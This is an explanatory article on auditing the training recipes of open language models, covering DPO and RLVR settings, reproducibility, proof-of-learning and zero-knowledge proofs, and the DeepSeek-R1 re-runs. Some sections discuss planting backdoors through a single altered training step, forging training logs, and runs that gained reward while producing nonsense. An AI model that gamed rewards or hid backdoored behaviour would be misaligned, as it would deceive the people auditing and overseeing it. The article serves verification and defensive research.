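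Auditors can't compare β across configs without checking the loss type. *3D-Properties* (2024) takes a β of 0.1 from the original DPO paper and describes β as the algorithm's most sensitive parameter. Ai2's DPO command has a β of 5, but this doesn't make the penalty 50 times as strong, because Ai2's loss divides by answer length. A β of 5 has the same effect as an ordinary β of 5/50 = 0.1 when both answers are 50 tokens long, and of 0.01 when both are 500 tokens long. The formula for the optimum holds exactly only for ordinary DPO, but swapping the preference labels reverses the direction of training under either loss.

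Many recent configs have no β. Ai2 dropped the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B, also disables it. Without the penalty, the model that maximises the reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. How close the trained model gets to this depends on the learning rate, the number of updates and a limit called clipping, which removes the incentive to change an answer's probability too much in one update. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* sets the thresholds at a 20 per cent decrease and a 28 per cent increase. The model can still change a lot over many updates.

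The length of training can affect a model's alignment, even though it looks like a technical setting. After releasing Olmo 3 32B Think, Ai2 resumed its reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, with more passes over the same dataset. The run went from 750 steps to 2,300, and the model's average on Ai2's safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The dataset covered mathematics, code, instruction-following and general chat, with no separate category for safety. In Tülu 3's 8B and 70B models, safety scores had fallen slightly during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Either change would have been hard to predict from the configs.

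#### Recovering the direction from checkpoints

An auditor with the right checkpoints can recover some of what the config leaves out. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and the last term is the same for every answer to a prompt. So the answer whose probability rose by the larger factor is the one that training favoured. *V-STaR* (2024) puts this to practical use by training a model with DPO to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones and then using the model's probabilities to judge new solutions.

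An auditor with the checkpoints from before and after Tülu 3's DPO stage could write a refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request, then compute how much the stage changed the length-normalized log-probability of each. This requires both checkpoints but no private data. Some developers, such as Reflection AI, released only the final weights, so the test can't be run on their models. The result measures what the model learned, which may differ from what the graders chose, since the model could have learned the tendency from preference pairs on other subjects.

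### Auditing a reward program

The argument about hidden direction is weaker for RLVR, because the reward is a program that anyone can read. XTuner, an open-source training library, has a typical one for school mathematics problems. It extracts the final number from the model's response. By default, the response scores 1 if the number matches the answer key, and it scores 0 if there is no number. A wrong number earns the "format_score", which is 0 unless the developer changes it. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* contains a similar function, which looks for the model's last boxed answer. NVIDIA adapted the file from verl, another open training library, so a flaw in the original could affect models from several developers.

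From code like this, an auditor can prove that any two responses with the same extracted answer get the same score from the answer check, whatever else they contain. If the final number is right, a response with a false explanation or an invented citation scores as high as an honest one. Testing the finished model could not establish this as firmly, because tests cover only the prompts someone tried. However, this finding is about the reward, and the model may still be honest, because SFT and DPO also shape it and honest reasoning often helps a model reach the right number.

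Rewarding format can have a larger effect than the config suggests. For Tülu 3.1, a later version of the 8B model, Ai2 switched to group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This algorithm has the model write several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Ai2 points out that rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 therefore produce the same training signal as 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. In both groups, the rewarded answer gets +2 and the others get −0.5.

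Suppose a developer sets "format_score" to 0.1, and all five answers to a hard problem are wrong but one contains a number that the program can extract. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, and after GRPO's rescaling that answer also gets +2. On every problem the model can't solve, the bonus therefore has the same effect as a reward ten times its size. Ai2 found that adding a format reward directly made the length of responses to unsolved problems fluctuate, because training could favour a very long wrong answer just for having the right format. By default, its faster script now gives credit for a correct answer only if the format is right too. The rescaling also means that an auditor can't simply put the raw rewards into the formula for the optimum.

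#### The prompts still matter

Even when a reward program is fully published, its effect depends on the training prompts. For example, a program might check whether a response has exactly three paragraphs. If a prompt in the private data asks for a phishing email of that length, a model that writes the email earns the reward, and a model that declines in one sentence earns nothing. An auditor can't tell from the code whether the data contains such prompts. An auditor of Tülu 3 can search for them because its RLVR prompts are public.

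The answer key is also data, and if it contains errors, the program rewards the model for repeating them. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a prompt when every answer in the group gets the same score, so Ai2's faster script skips those groups. Only the training logs could show which prompts had any effect, because that depended on how well the model was doing when it reached them.

Some reinforcement learning also uses a model as the judge. For open-ended chat, Olmo 3's training used Qwen3 32B to score responses from 0 to 1. This is harder to audit than a short program, but Ai2 published the judge's prompts, and anyone can download the model's weights. An auditor could give the judge a flattering answer and a candid one to the same question and see which scores higher. If a developer keeps its judge private, auditors can't run this test and, as with DPO code published without the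 preference pairs, can't tell from the code which answers training favored.

### What the files leave out or get wrong

A training command gives the settings a run started with, but it seldom shows how the developer chose what to release. Tülu 3's 8B RLVR command saves a checkpoint every 100 steps and allows up to ten million answers. At 224 answers per step, a full run would produce more than 400 checkpoints. The command doesn't show when Ai2 stopped the run or which checkpoint it kept. Tülu 3.1's command has loops for trying several learning rates and values of β, but each loop contains only one value, and the experiment's name includes "lr_scan". Ai2 probably tried other learning rates and removed them from the command before publishing it.

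Ai2 selected Olmo 3 models partly on people's impressions of their answers. It tried candidate checkpoints on informal questions, which it calls "vibe tests", and built the final SFT version of the reasoning model by merging two checkpoints trained at different learning rates. For the non-reasoning model, it weighed benchmark averages, answer length and vibe tests. Someone who preferred warmer or blunter answers could have released a different model from the same training runs. An auditor would have to ask Ai2 for the test questions and the rejected candidates.

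A config may also refer to other models that shaped the one under audit. Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct* links to Tülu 3's reward model, so an outsider can test it directly. Distillation recipes are harder to check. The student learns to match its teacher's probabilities, so the best possible student is a copy of the teacher. If the config only names an unreleased teacher, auditors can learn almost nothing from it about the behaviour the teacher passes on. Lambert and Timbers count six specialists behind DeepSeek V3.2, each of which needed its own training. A model can also affect the result without appearing in the final stage's config. Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training, and its reward model only selected the answers for the next part of each round.

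#### Defaults and changing code

Much of a recipe is in settings that don't appear in the command. Ai2's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* states that the length-adjusted loss is the library's default, so a command that doesn't set a loss type would still use it. The same command in another library might run ordinary DPO, and a β of 5 would then mean something quite different.

Defaults and code also change. Ai2 warned in 2024 that open-instruct was a research codebase with no guarantee of backward compatibility. Ai2 has since replaced the program that checks instruction-following, and reproducing Tülu 3 now requires selecting the older class, "IFEvalVerifierOld". An auditor who read the newer class would be studying a reward function that wasn't used to train Tülu 3.

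A copy of the commands that Ai2 published in March 2025 includes the setting "reduce_loss sum" for SFT. This setting controls how the code combines the loss across tokens, which affects how much weight short refusals get. The current commands don't include it. Ai2 may have made the sum the default or removed the option, and an auditor would need the code from the right date to find out.

#### Bugs

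The setting prevents the averaging error that Lambert and colleagues changed their code to avoid. Developers found the error in common training libraries in 2024. It occurred during gradient accumulation, which splits a batch too large for a processor's memory into pieces and combines the results. The libraries weighted every piece equally, regardless of how many tokens it contained. Developers corrected the error, but two people who ran the same config, one before the correction and one after, could get different models and find nothing in the config to explain the difference.

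Bugs in evaluation code can change a safety score without any change to the model. When Ai2 released a larger version of OLMo 2, it also published higher safety scores for the existing 7B and 13B models. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* attributes the increase to a bug in the evaluation tools used for the original release. An auditor who retested the same weights would have found a discrepancy with the original scores that the training config could not help explain.

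### A checklist for reading a recipe

1. Save the exact revision of the code, the software versions, and every dataset and model that the config names.
2. List the settings that the config omits and find their defaults in that revision.
3. Read β together with the loss type, the answer lengths and any rescaling of rewards.
4. For each preference dataset, grader or teacher that is private, record the direction of its influence as unknown.
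5. Follow the reward code from the response to the final number, then run it on a correct answer with a false explanation and on a refusal.
6. Inspect the chat template for a default system prompt.
7. Compare the config with the paper and with older copies of the same page.
8. Ask the developer how it chose the released checkpoint, and request the logs. Ai2 lists a link to the experiment record under each Tülu 3 command, but marks it for internal members.

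## Checking that the released weights came from the recipe

For almost every language model released so far, an auditor who tested an origin claim by running the full recipe would get weights that don't exactly match the released ones, even if the developer had been honest and had published all its data.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Computers store a model's weights in floating-point format, which keeps a limited number of digits, and they round after nearly every calculation. As a result, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000 both times, so the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

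Training a language model involves many long sums, and rounding can make their results depend on the order of addition. A graphics processor (GPU) may split a sum across thousands of lanes and combine the parts in a pattern that depends on the chip, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) gives other reasons why results differ between chips. Some chips compute a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs turn extremely small numbers into zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different random numbers on different types of chip because each type has its own generator. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences carry forward into the rest of the run.

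Many training frameworks have a deterministic mode, which makes a calculation give the same result every time on the same machine. Bitwise reproducibility is stricter because it requires the result to be identical, down to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware. A developer can repeat its own run in deterministic mode, but an auditor with another type of GPU will still get different weights.

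The auditor could rent the same hardware as the developer. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report that making training deterministic slowed it by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs. With a slowdown that small, many developers could make their post-training repeatable, provided they also released the data, the seed, the software versions and the layout of the cluster. This is harder for very large models because developers often split single layers across several GPUs, and the deterministic settings now available for communication between those GPUs cut its bandwidth by 64 to 89 per cent.

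### Open-1B

Gensyn, a company that builds software for running machine learning on untrusted computers, trained the 1.61-billion-parameter model Open-1B so that outsiders could repeat any training step exactly on different hardware. Training used 400 billion tokens and 48 GPUs in six machines. Gensyn's software library, RepOps, adds numbers in a fixed order and uses one rounding convention on every chip. Where chips differ in ability, RepOps follows the least capable one. For example, it replaces very small numbers with zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs do. It computes each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, which gives the same value on any chip.

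The data has to arrive in the same order too. With an ordinary data loader, changing the number of GPUs changes which examples share a batch. Gensyn instead defined a single stream of text that depends only on the seed and the lists of data files. Adding GPUs changes which GPU loads a given piece of text, but each training step still uses the same pieces.

At every step, the software computed a hash of the data, the weights, the gradients (the directions in which to adjust the weights) and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Gensyn also saved a full checkpoint every 100 steps. To check a step, an auditor's computer loads the state from before it and repeats each of the 48 GPUs' share of the work in turn, adding the gradients in the order the cluster used. It then updates the weights and hashes the result. A match shows that the declared data and code turn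 one published state into the next. If even one bit differs, the hash will not match. Auditors can do this on consumer NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. To check step 150, an auditor presumably has to replay every step from the checkpoint at step 100.

Gensyn had to use this system during training. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments, each of which restarted from the latest checkpoint and repeated some earlier steps. Gensyn compared the hashes of the repeated steps to validate each restart.

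This exactness slows training. On six machines, RepOps trained the model about 5.2 times more slowly than an optimised version in PyTorch, a standard training framework. Hashing added about six seconds to every step, which raised the slowdown to about 6.7 times. The run used about 5 per cent of the GPUs' theoretical peak, compared with 27 per cent for PyTorch on the same machines. The slowdown also limited how much text Gensyn could train on. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, while Ai2's OLMo 2 1B, which trained on ten times as many tokens, averaged 31.9.

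Replaying a step requires the data for that step, which is the larger problem for an audit of alignment. Gensyn could publish everything because it used public collections of web text, code and mathematics. The auditable run covers only pretraining, so nobody has yet used this system to check a stage that teaches a model what to refuse. SFT and DPO use the same basic operations as pretraining, so the method should carry over to them if the developer releases the training examples.

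RepOps is proprietary, so unless auditors can inspect its source code, they have to rely on Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's model. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps's conventions in enough detail that another group could try to write its own version, which would make the audit more independent.

A successful audit also would not show that the data was harmless. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure does not remove a model's biases. It does rule out undisclosed data, so an auditor who finds a bias knows which examples to search for the cause.

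### How many steps an auditor has to replay

Replaying all of Open-1B's training on one computer is impractical, so Gensyn wants many people to check different steps. Suppose a dishonest developer altered m of a run's N steps, and auditors replay n steps that they choose at random. The probability that they miss every altered step is

$$\frac{\binom{N-m}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}} \approx \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^m$$

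Setting this to one half gives

$$n \approx N\left(1-2^{-1/m}\right)$$

Open-1B's run had 80,957 steps. If ten of them were false, auditors would have to replay about 5,420 steps for an even chance of catching at least one, and about 21,000 for a 95 per cent chance. If only one were false, they would have to replay about 40,480, half the run, for an even chance of catching it.

Training took 27.8 days on 48 GPUs, or about 1,330 GPU-days. Replaying 5,420 steps at the same efficiency would take about 90 GPU-days, which a group of volunteers could manage for a model of this size.

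If auditors have to start each replay from a checkpoint, it makes sense for them to replay whole blocks of 100 steps. The run has 810 of these blocks. If ten altered steps are in ten different blocks, replaying 54 random blocks gives an even chance of catching at least one, for about the same amount of work as before. But a dishonest developer could put all ten in the same block, and auditors would then have to replay 405 blocks to have the same chance.

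A developer might need to alter only one step to plant a backdoor. For most of the run, each step trained on 1,152 sequences of text, and Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough. Random checks are therefore likely to reveal a substantially different dataset, but they could easily miss a small, targeted change. Ruling out such a change requires checking every step, which volunteers would have to coordinate. If they each picked steps at random, about 37 per cent of the steps would still be unchecked after they had done as much work as one full replay.

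### Logs and referees

Few developers will accept a fivefold slowdown. The alternative is to compare weights approximately and allow for differences between chips. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a method in which the developer saves the weights every k steps, along with a record of which examples it used and in what order. An auditor loads the saved weights from step t, repeats the next k steps and compares the result, W′, with the developer's next saved weights, W. The check passes if

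$$d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) < \delta$$

where d measures the distance between two sets of weights. The tolerance δ has to be larger than the differences that hardware causes, but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs. To save work, the auditor repeats only some of the intervals, such as those where the weights moved furthest.

Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning mainly to settle disputes over who owns a model and to check work that a developer had outsourced. They argued that someone who had stolen the final weights would need at least as much computing to fake a training history as to train the model honestly. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), a group that includes several of the method's inventors, showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that this was wrong. They produced false histories that passed the check using a fraction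 of the computing that earlier attacks needed. They concluded that a provably robust version requires a better understanding of how training works, partly because nobody can yet predict how much difference the hardware should cause. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists building a version that resists such attacks as a problem for future research.

Even a version of proof-of-learning that resisted cheap forgery would leave a gap in an alignment audit. *zkDL* (2023) points out that proof-of-learning assumes a cheat wants to avoid the cost of training. But a developer that planted a backdoor, or trained on data it didn't want to disclose, would already have paid for the training and might be willing to pay again to produce a convincing log.

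Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud developed a related method, proof-of-training-data, for checking a developer's account of what a model trained on. Donaghy and colleagues class both it and proof-of-learning as heuristics that give only probabilistic evidence and could miss a backdoor that depends on a few examples. Either method could still expose a developer that had swapped most of its data, and neither makes training five times slower.

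Two parties who can reproduce each other's calculations exactly can settle a disagreement with little computation. In Gensyn's *Verde*, a trainer and a verifier both run the task and keep hashes of their intermediate checkpoints. If their results differ, the system finds the first training step on which they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. Referees recompute only that operation. For a run as long as Open-1B's, a binary search finds the step in at most 17 comparisons.

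Verde gives the right answer as long as at least one verifier is honest. But that verifier has to run the whole task before it can dispute a result, which requires all the data and about as much computing as the original run. Verde would suit a large organisation that wanted to challenge a developer's claim in front of a regulator with few GPUs. It doesn't help an auditor who can't afford to repeat the training or has no access to the data.

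### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that a calculation followed stated rules without revealing the private numbers in it. The auditor could then check whether the released weights came from the recipe while the training data stays private. Secure hardware provides similar assurance faster, but the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

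The developer first publishes commitments, short fingerprints that fix the dataset and the starting weights so that nobody can change them later. Software then converts each training step into a very large set of equations, and the developer proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes sumcheck, the main technique for matrix multiplication. Sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round the auditor sends a random number and the developer answers with a simple polynomial, and a false claim almost certainly leads to a contradiction.

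Checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing it is slow because the developer has to recompute every intermediate value in exact arithmetic and commit to it. Most progress on proofs for language models has been for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) introduced proofs for single LoRA steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports faster proofs and a way to combine them into one certificate for a whole run. However, Xia and colleagues list the size of the model used in that paper as not reported, which makes the speeds hard to compare.

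Proofs of full training, in which every weight can change, exist only for much smaller networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that zkDL takes under a second per update on a small network. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite about 15 minutes per update for a system called Kaizen on an image classifier. They consider proofs of full training impractical for large language models with current techniques.

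| System | What the developer proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | One full training update | 8 layers, 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One full training update | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| *VeriLoRA* | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step | Size not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
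| Liang and colleagues | A score on text the auditor chose | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

Proving a training step with VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times longer than running it, but is still feasible. A run of 3,000 steps would take between four and nine days to prove on one GPU. A developer could also prove only the steps that an auditor picked at random, as an earlier system called VeriML did for simpler models. The chance of missing an altered step would then follow the same formula as for Open-1B.

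A harder problem is that these proofs use exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas GPUs round floating-point numbers. The developer has to convert the model first, so the proof covers a slightly different calculation from an ordinary training run's. These proofs are therefore poorly suited to showing where existing weights came from. A developer would have to plan for them before training and accept some loss of quality, which Akgül and colleagues put at a 2 to 3 per cent rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

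Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way around the arithmetic problem. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure in advance, publish hashes of intermediate results during training, and let the auditor's equipment record the traffic between machines. The auditor would then challenge random parts of the run, and the developer would prove that the GPUs' actual floating-point results followed from the committed inputs. They estimate that this would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, excluding the proofs, and that a working demonstration is about three years away. Their design covers only the pretraining of dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) and leaves reinforcement learning for later work. The estimate is a reason to fund the research, but auditors can't rely on the method until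 someone builds it.

A perfect proof would show that a dataset with a particular fingerprint, together with the published code, produced the released weights. It would reveal little about what the data taught the model, because the preference pairs could favour either candour or flattery. The developer can prove some facts about the data at the same time. Akgül and colleagues' system, for example, enforces quotas for different sources and licences. Proving that graders preferred honest answers would be much harder, because someone would first have to define honesty as a calculation.

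Liang and colleagues' protocol lets a developer prove a model's test score without revealing its weights. The developer commits to a set of weights, the auditor then picks test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. Because the developer commits before seeing the test, it can't adjust the model to suit it. That would be valuable for a closed model, but an auditor of an open-weight model can simply run the test. By design, the proof contains no information about how the developer trained the model.

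### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to check that the weights came from the recipe, because the model writes its own training text. Even if all the prompts and the reward program are released, they don't determine what the model will learn from, since that also depends on the answers it gives. Ortega, Decker and Boneville note in *Introducing REE*, another Gensyn publication, that the same model, prompt and settings can produce different text on different hardware. If a rounding difference changes one token, the rest of the answer may change too, and so may the reward. Two runs of the same recipe could soon be training on quite different text.

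An auditor can avoid this problem by asking the developer for the saved answers and rewards. With those and the relevant checkpoints, the auditor can repeat individual updates and compare the weights. But the auditor also has to find out whether the model generated the answers. A developer could insert text written by people or by another model and log it as the model's own, which would turn part of the reinforcement learning into training on undisclosed examples.

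An auditor can load the checkpoint that supposedly wrote a logged answer and compute the probability it gives to each token. If the model would almost never have written that text, the log is suspect. This check works despite small hardware differences, but it can't detect whether a developer generated 100 answers and logged only the ten most flattering.

Projects that train models on strangers' computers face the same problem, because a contributor might send in fake text to collect a payment. In Templar Research's *grail-v0*, a decentralised reinforcement learning system, contributors submit proofs with the text they generate, and the system verifies the proofs before training on the text. Ortega and colleagues' tool instead makes generation reproducible and issues a receipt that ties the output to the model, prompt and settings. A developer could adopt either idea inside its own cluster,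 though an auditor would still need the logs.

Zero-knowledge proofs of the generated text are possible but slow. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning used 224 answers per step for the 8-billion-parameter model. Xia and colleagues list a system, DeepProve, that can prove 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. If each answer had 500 tokens, proving one step's answers at that rate would take almost 11 hours. They also list a company's figure of 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one GPU, which would reduce the time to about 35 minutes. Both estimates cover only generating the answers, and the developer would still have to prove the update to the weights.

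On-policy distillation has all these difficulties, and to repeat a step of Nemotron 3 Ultra's distillation, an auditor would also need either the unreleased teacher models or a record of their outputs for every token.

### What an auditor can check without any data

If the developer releases more than one checkpoint, an auditor can subtract one from another to see how much each weight changed. Post-training usually changes the weights only slightly. Two models trained from different random weights end up with unrelated weights, even if they behave alike. So if a finished model's weights are very close to those of the base model named in the recipe, the two almost certainly share an origin. The same comparison can expose a developer that claims to have trained a model from scratch but started from someone else's. If the base model isn't available, Akgül and colleagues mention tests that assign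 a model to a family based on its responses, though this is weaker evidence because one model can learn to imitate another.

The published settings also limit how far the weights could have moved. Most developers train with Adam or a close variant, an algorithm that scales each update by the recent size of the gradients. For a weight w and a learning rate η at each of T steps, this means that

$$|w_T - w_0| \;\le\; c \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t$$

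apart from small effects of rounding and of weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero. With Adam's default settings, c can't exceed about 7.3, and in practice it is usually below 1. Suppose a config lists 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0000005. The sum is 0.001, so no weight could have moved by more than about 0.0073. If the auditor finds that many moved by 0.02, the published settings did not produce the released model.

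LoRA leaves a more distinctive trace. It changes each weight matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, and the rank of that product (the number of independent directions in it) can't exceed the number given in the config. An auditor can subtract the base weights from the released ones and compute the rank of the difference. If the config gives a rank of 16 and the difference has hundreds of strong directions, the developer did something else to the model.

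Auditors can fully verify a model merge without any data, because merging is ordinary arithmetic on the weights. Marin's Snowball and Ai2's Olmo 3 both include merged models. If the developer releases the parent models and the formula, anyone can repeat the merge on a single machine, and the result should match the released weights to within rounding. The parent models' training would still need a separate check.

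For stages that involve training, comparing weights is much better at disproving a claim about a model's origin than at confirming one. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a DPO dataset could move the weights about as far as training on the original dataset would. Mixing in a few hundred undisclosed examples would probably make no visible difference. If every comparison comes out as expected, the auditor can say that the released model descends from the named base model and that the published settings could have produced a change of that size. The auditor still has to trust the developer about whether those settings were used and what data the model was trained on.

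## Re-running the recipe with substitute data

An auditor without a model's private data can't reproduce its training exactly, but can run the published recipe on other data and compare the result with the released model. This is a substitute-data re-run. From January 2025, about twenty projects tried to rebuild all or part of one model, DeepSeek-R1, and together they provide a good record of what such re-runs can establish.

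### The DeepSeek-R1 re-runs

R1 is an open-weight reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek developed it and described the method but kept the data private. The main training was reinforcement learning with GRPO, with rewards for correct answers and for the right format. DeepSeek also made smaller models by fine-tuning existing open ones, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen family, on about 800,000 examples. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the re-runs, about 600,000 of these were reasoning problems and 200,000 were general tasks such as writing and role-play. R1 apparently wrote the answers, though DeepSeek gave few details.

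DeepSeek's report gives no training settings for the smaller models, so teams repeating the work had to guess them. Zhang and colleagues collected typical settings from these re-runs. Common learning rates were 0.00001 and 0.00005, a fivefold difference. Teams also had to choose the problems and decide which of R1's answers to keep. One project, Bespoke-Stratos, raised the share of examples it kept from 25 to 73 per cent by checking the mathematics answers with GPT-4o-mini instead of fixed rules.

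The table shows the survey's re-runs that fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The scores are for AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. "Instruct" means a version that Alibaba had already post-trained.

| Project | Examples | Subjects | Starting model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own 32B model | 800,000 | Mathematics, code, other reasoning, general tasks | Base | 72.6 |
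| AM | 1.4 million | Mathematics, code, other reasoning, general tasks | Base | 72.7 |
| Light-R1 | 76,000, then 3,600 | Mathematics | Instruct | 73.0 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | Mathematics, code, other reasoning | Instruct | 68.0 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | Mathematics, code, other reasoning | Instruct | 63.3 |
| LIMO | 817 | Mathematics | Instruct | 57.1 |
| s1K-1.1 | 1,000 | Mathematics, other reasoning | Instruct | 56.7 |

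The top three scores are within 0.4 points of each other, less than the 3.3 points a single AIME problem is worth. Yet AM's dataset was about 18 times the size of Light-R1's, which contained only mathematics. An auditor could not tell from the scores alone which of the three datasets was DeepSeek's, or whether DeepSeek's included any general conversation, where examples of refusals would most likely be. The scores can still count against some candidates, since models trained on the two smallest datasets scored about 15 points lower.

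Light-R1's match is even harder to interpret because the team started from an Instruct model, so the result also depends on Alibaba's post-training data. Leaked test questions could also cause a match. Of the fine-tuning datasets in the survey, only Light-R1 and LIMO have reports that describe properly removing problems that appear in the common benchmarks.

#### Training on the original model's answers

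Most of these teams got their example answers from R1. DeepSeek seems to have made its smaller models the same way, so the re-runs support its account of how it trained them. The re-runs are not independent evidence of how R1 was trained, because a student model would learn R1's skill from R1's answers whether R1 had acquired that skill through reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek reported, or by imitating an undisclosed model. Under the ACM's definitions these are reproductions, since the teams relied on one of DeepSeek's artifacts.

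An auditor who lacks the developer's safety data might substitute the released model's answers to harmful prompts. A model trained on those answers will probably refuse about as often as the released one, whatever the developer's private data contained, so the auditor could learn little about that data from similar refusal rates.

Hugging Face's *Open R1* is a project to rebuild all of R1 in three steps: distil R1 into smaller models, repeat the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero (a sister model that DeepSeek trained without example answers), and take a base model through the whole multi-stage process. Only the second and third steps would test DeepSeek's account of R1, and the project page marks only the first as complete, in May 2025.

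For that step, Hugging Face trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 350,000 of R1's solutions, starting from the same Qwen model as DeepSeek. The model card, *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, describes it as replicating the reasoning abilities of DeepSeek's version. This is fair for three of the four tests: Hugging Face's model scored 52.7 to DeepSeek's 51.3 on AIME 2024, 52.8 to 52.4 on graduate-level science, and 39.4 to 37.4 on programming. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it scored 89.0 to DeepSeek's 93.5, a gap of about 22 problems that an auditor who looked only at AIME would have missed.

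Hugging Face also re-tested DeepSeek's own models. On AIME 2024, the 32B model scored 69.7, compared with the 72.6 DeepSeek reported, and the 70B model scored 63.0, compared with 70.0. DeepSeek had disclosed only that it sampled between 4 and 64 answers per question, so Hugging Face had to guess the number for each benchmark. The 2.9-point difference between the two tests of the same 32B weights is about seven times the spread of the top three scores in the table, so the near-tie among those three is partly luck.

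Accounts of who matched DeepSeek can conflict. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the OpenThoughts team's 32B model beat DeepSeek's on MATH-500 with 14 per cent of the data. Zhang and colleagues list the OpenThoughts model at 90.6 and DeepSeek's at 94.3. An auditor should test both models with the same tools and ignore the published figures.

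#### Repeating the reinforcement learning

Other teams repeated the reinforcement learning. Some started from an ordinary base model and had it generate its own reasoning. Their results are more independent evidence because they didn't train on R1's answers, and they confirm that rewarding correct answers can teach a model to reason. In one of these projects, TinyZero, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to correct its own mistakes on arithmetic and logic puzzles for less than $30 of computing.

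The method worked with several algorithms and rewards. DeepSeek used GRPO and rewarded accuracy and format. Open-Reasoner-Zero, one of the most successful re-runs, used PPO and rewarded only accuracy. DAPO used its own algorithm and included response length in the reward. A successful re-run therefore can't show which algorithm or reward the developer used, so an auditor needs the code and logs to check a design claim.

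### Re-runs with public data

Two projects that had the original data show how much else can go wrong. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 system for summarising Reddit posts, an early success for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI had published the human comparisons and its code.

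Huang and colleagues still found more than 20 details that they had to work out or get exactly right. OpenAI had trained on a million attempts at summaries but had only 116,722 posts, so Huang and colleagues made "an educated guess" that it had reshuffled and reused the posts. OpenAI's paper gave one formula for the starting values of the reward model's last layer, and the code used another with an extra square root. Huang and colleagues also inferred that a summary with no end marker had received a fixed score of −1. Using the end marker to pad short examples as well, a common shortcut, can stop a model from learning to end its output.

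The team trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds for each size. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the best 6.9B model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. Two of the 1B runs earned a higher reward in training, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time, and some of those summaries were long strings of words with no spaces. An auditor who ran the recipe only once and happened to get one of those seeds would have concluded that it didn't work.

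Size also affected what the reward models learned from the same human comparisons. The two larger ones agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences 73 and 77 per cent of the time, but the 1B reward model agreed only about 40 per cent of the time, which is below the 50 per cent expected by chance. GPT-3.5 isn't a perfect standard, but the difference suggests that if auditors re-run a recipe on a smaller model to save money, that model could end up with different preferences even if the data is the same.

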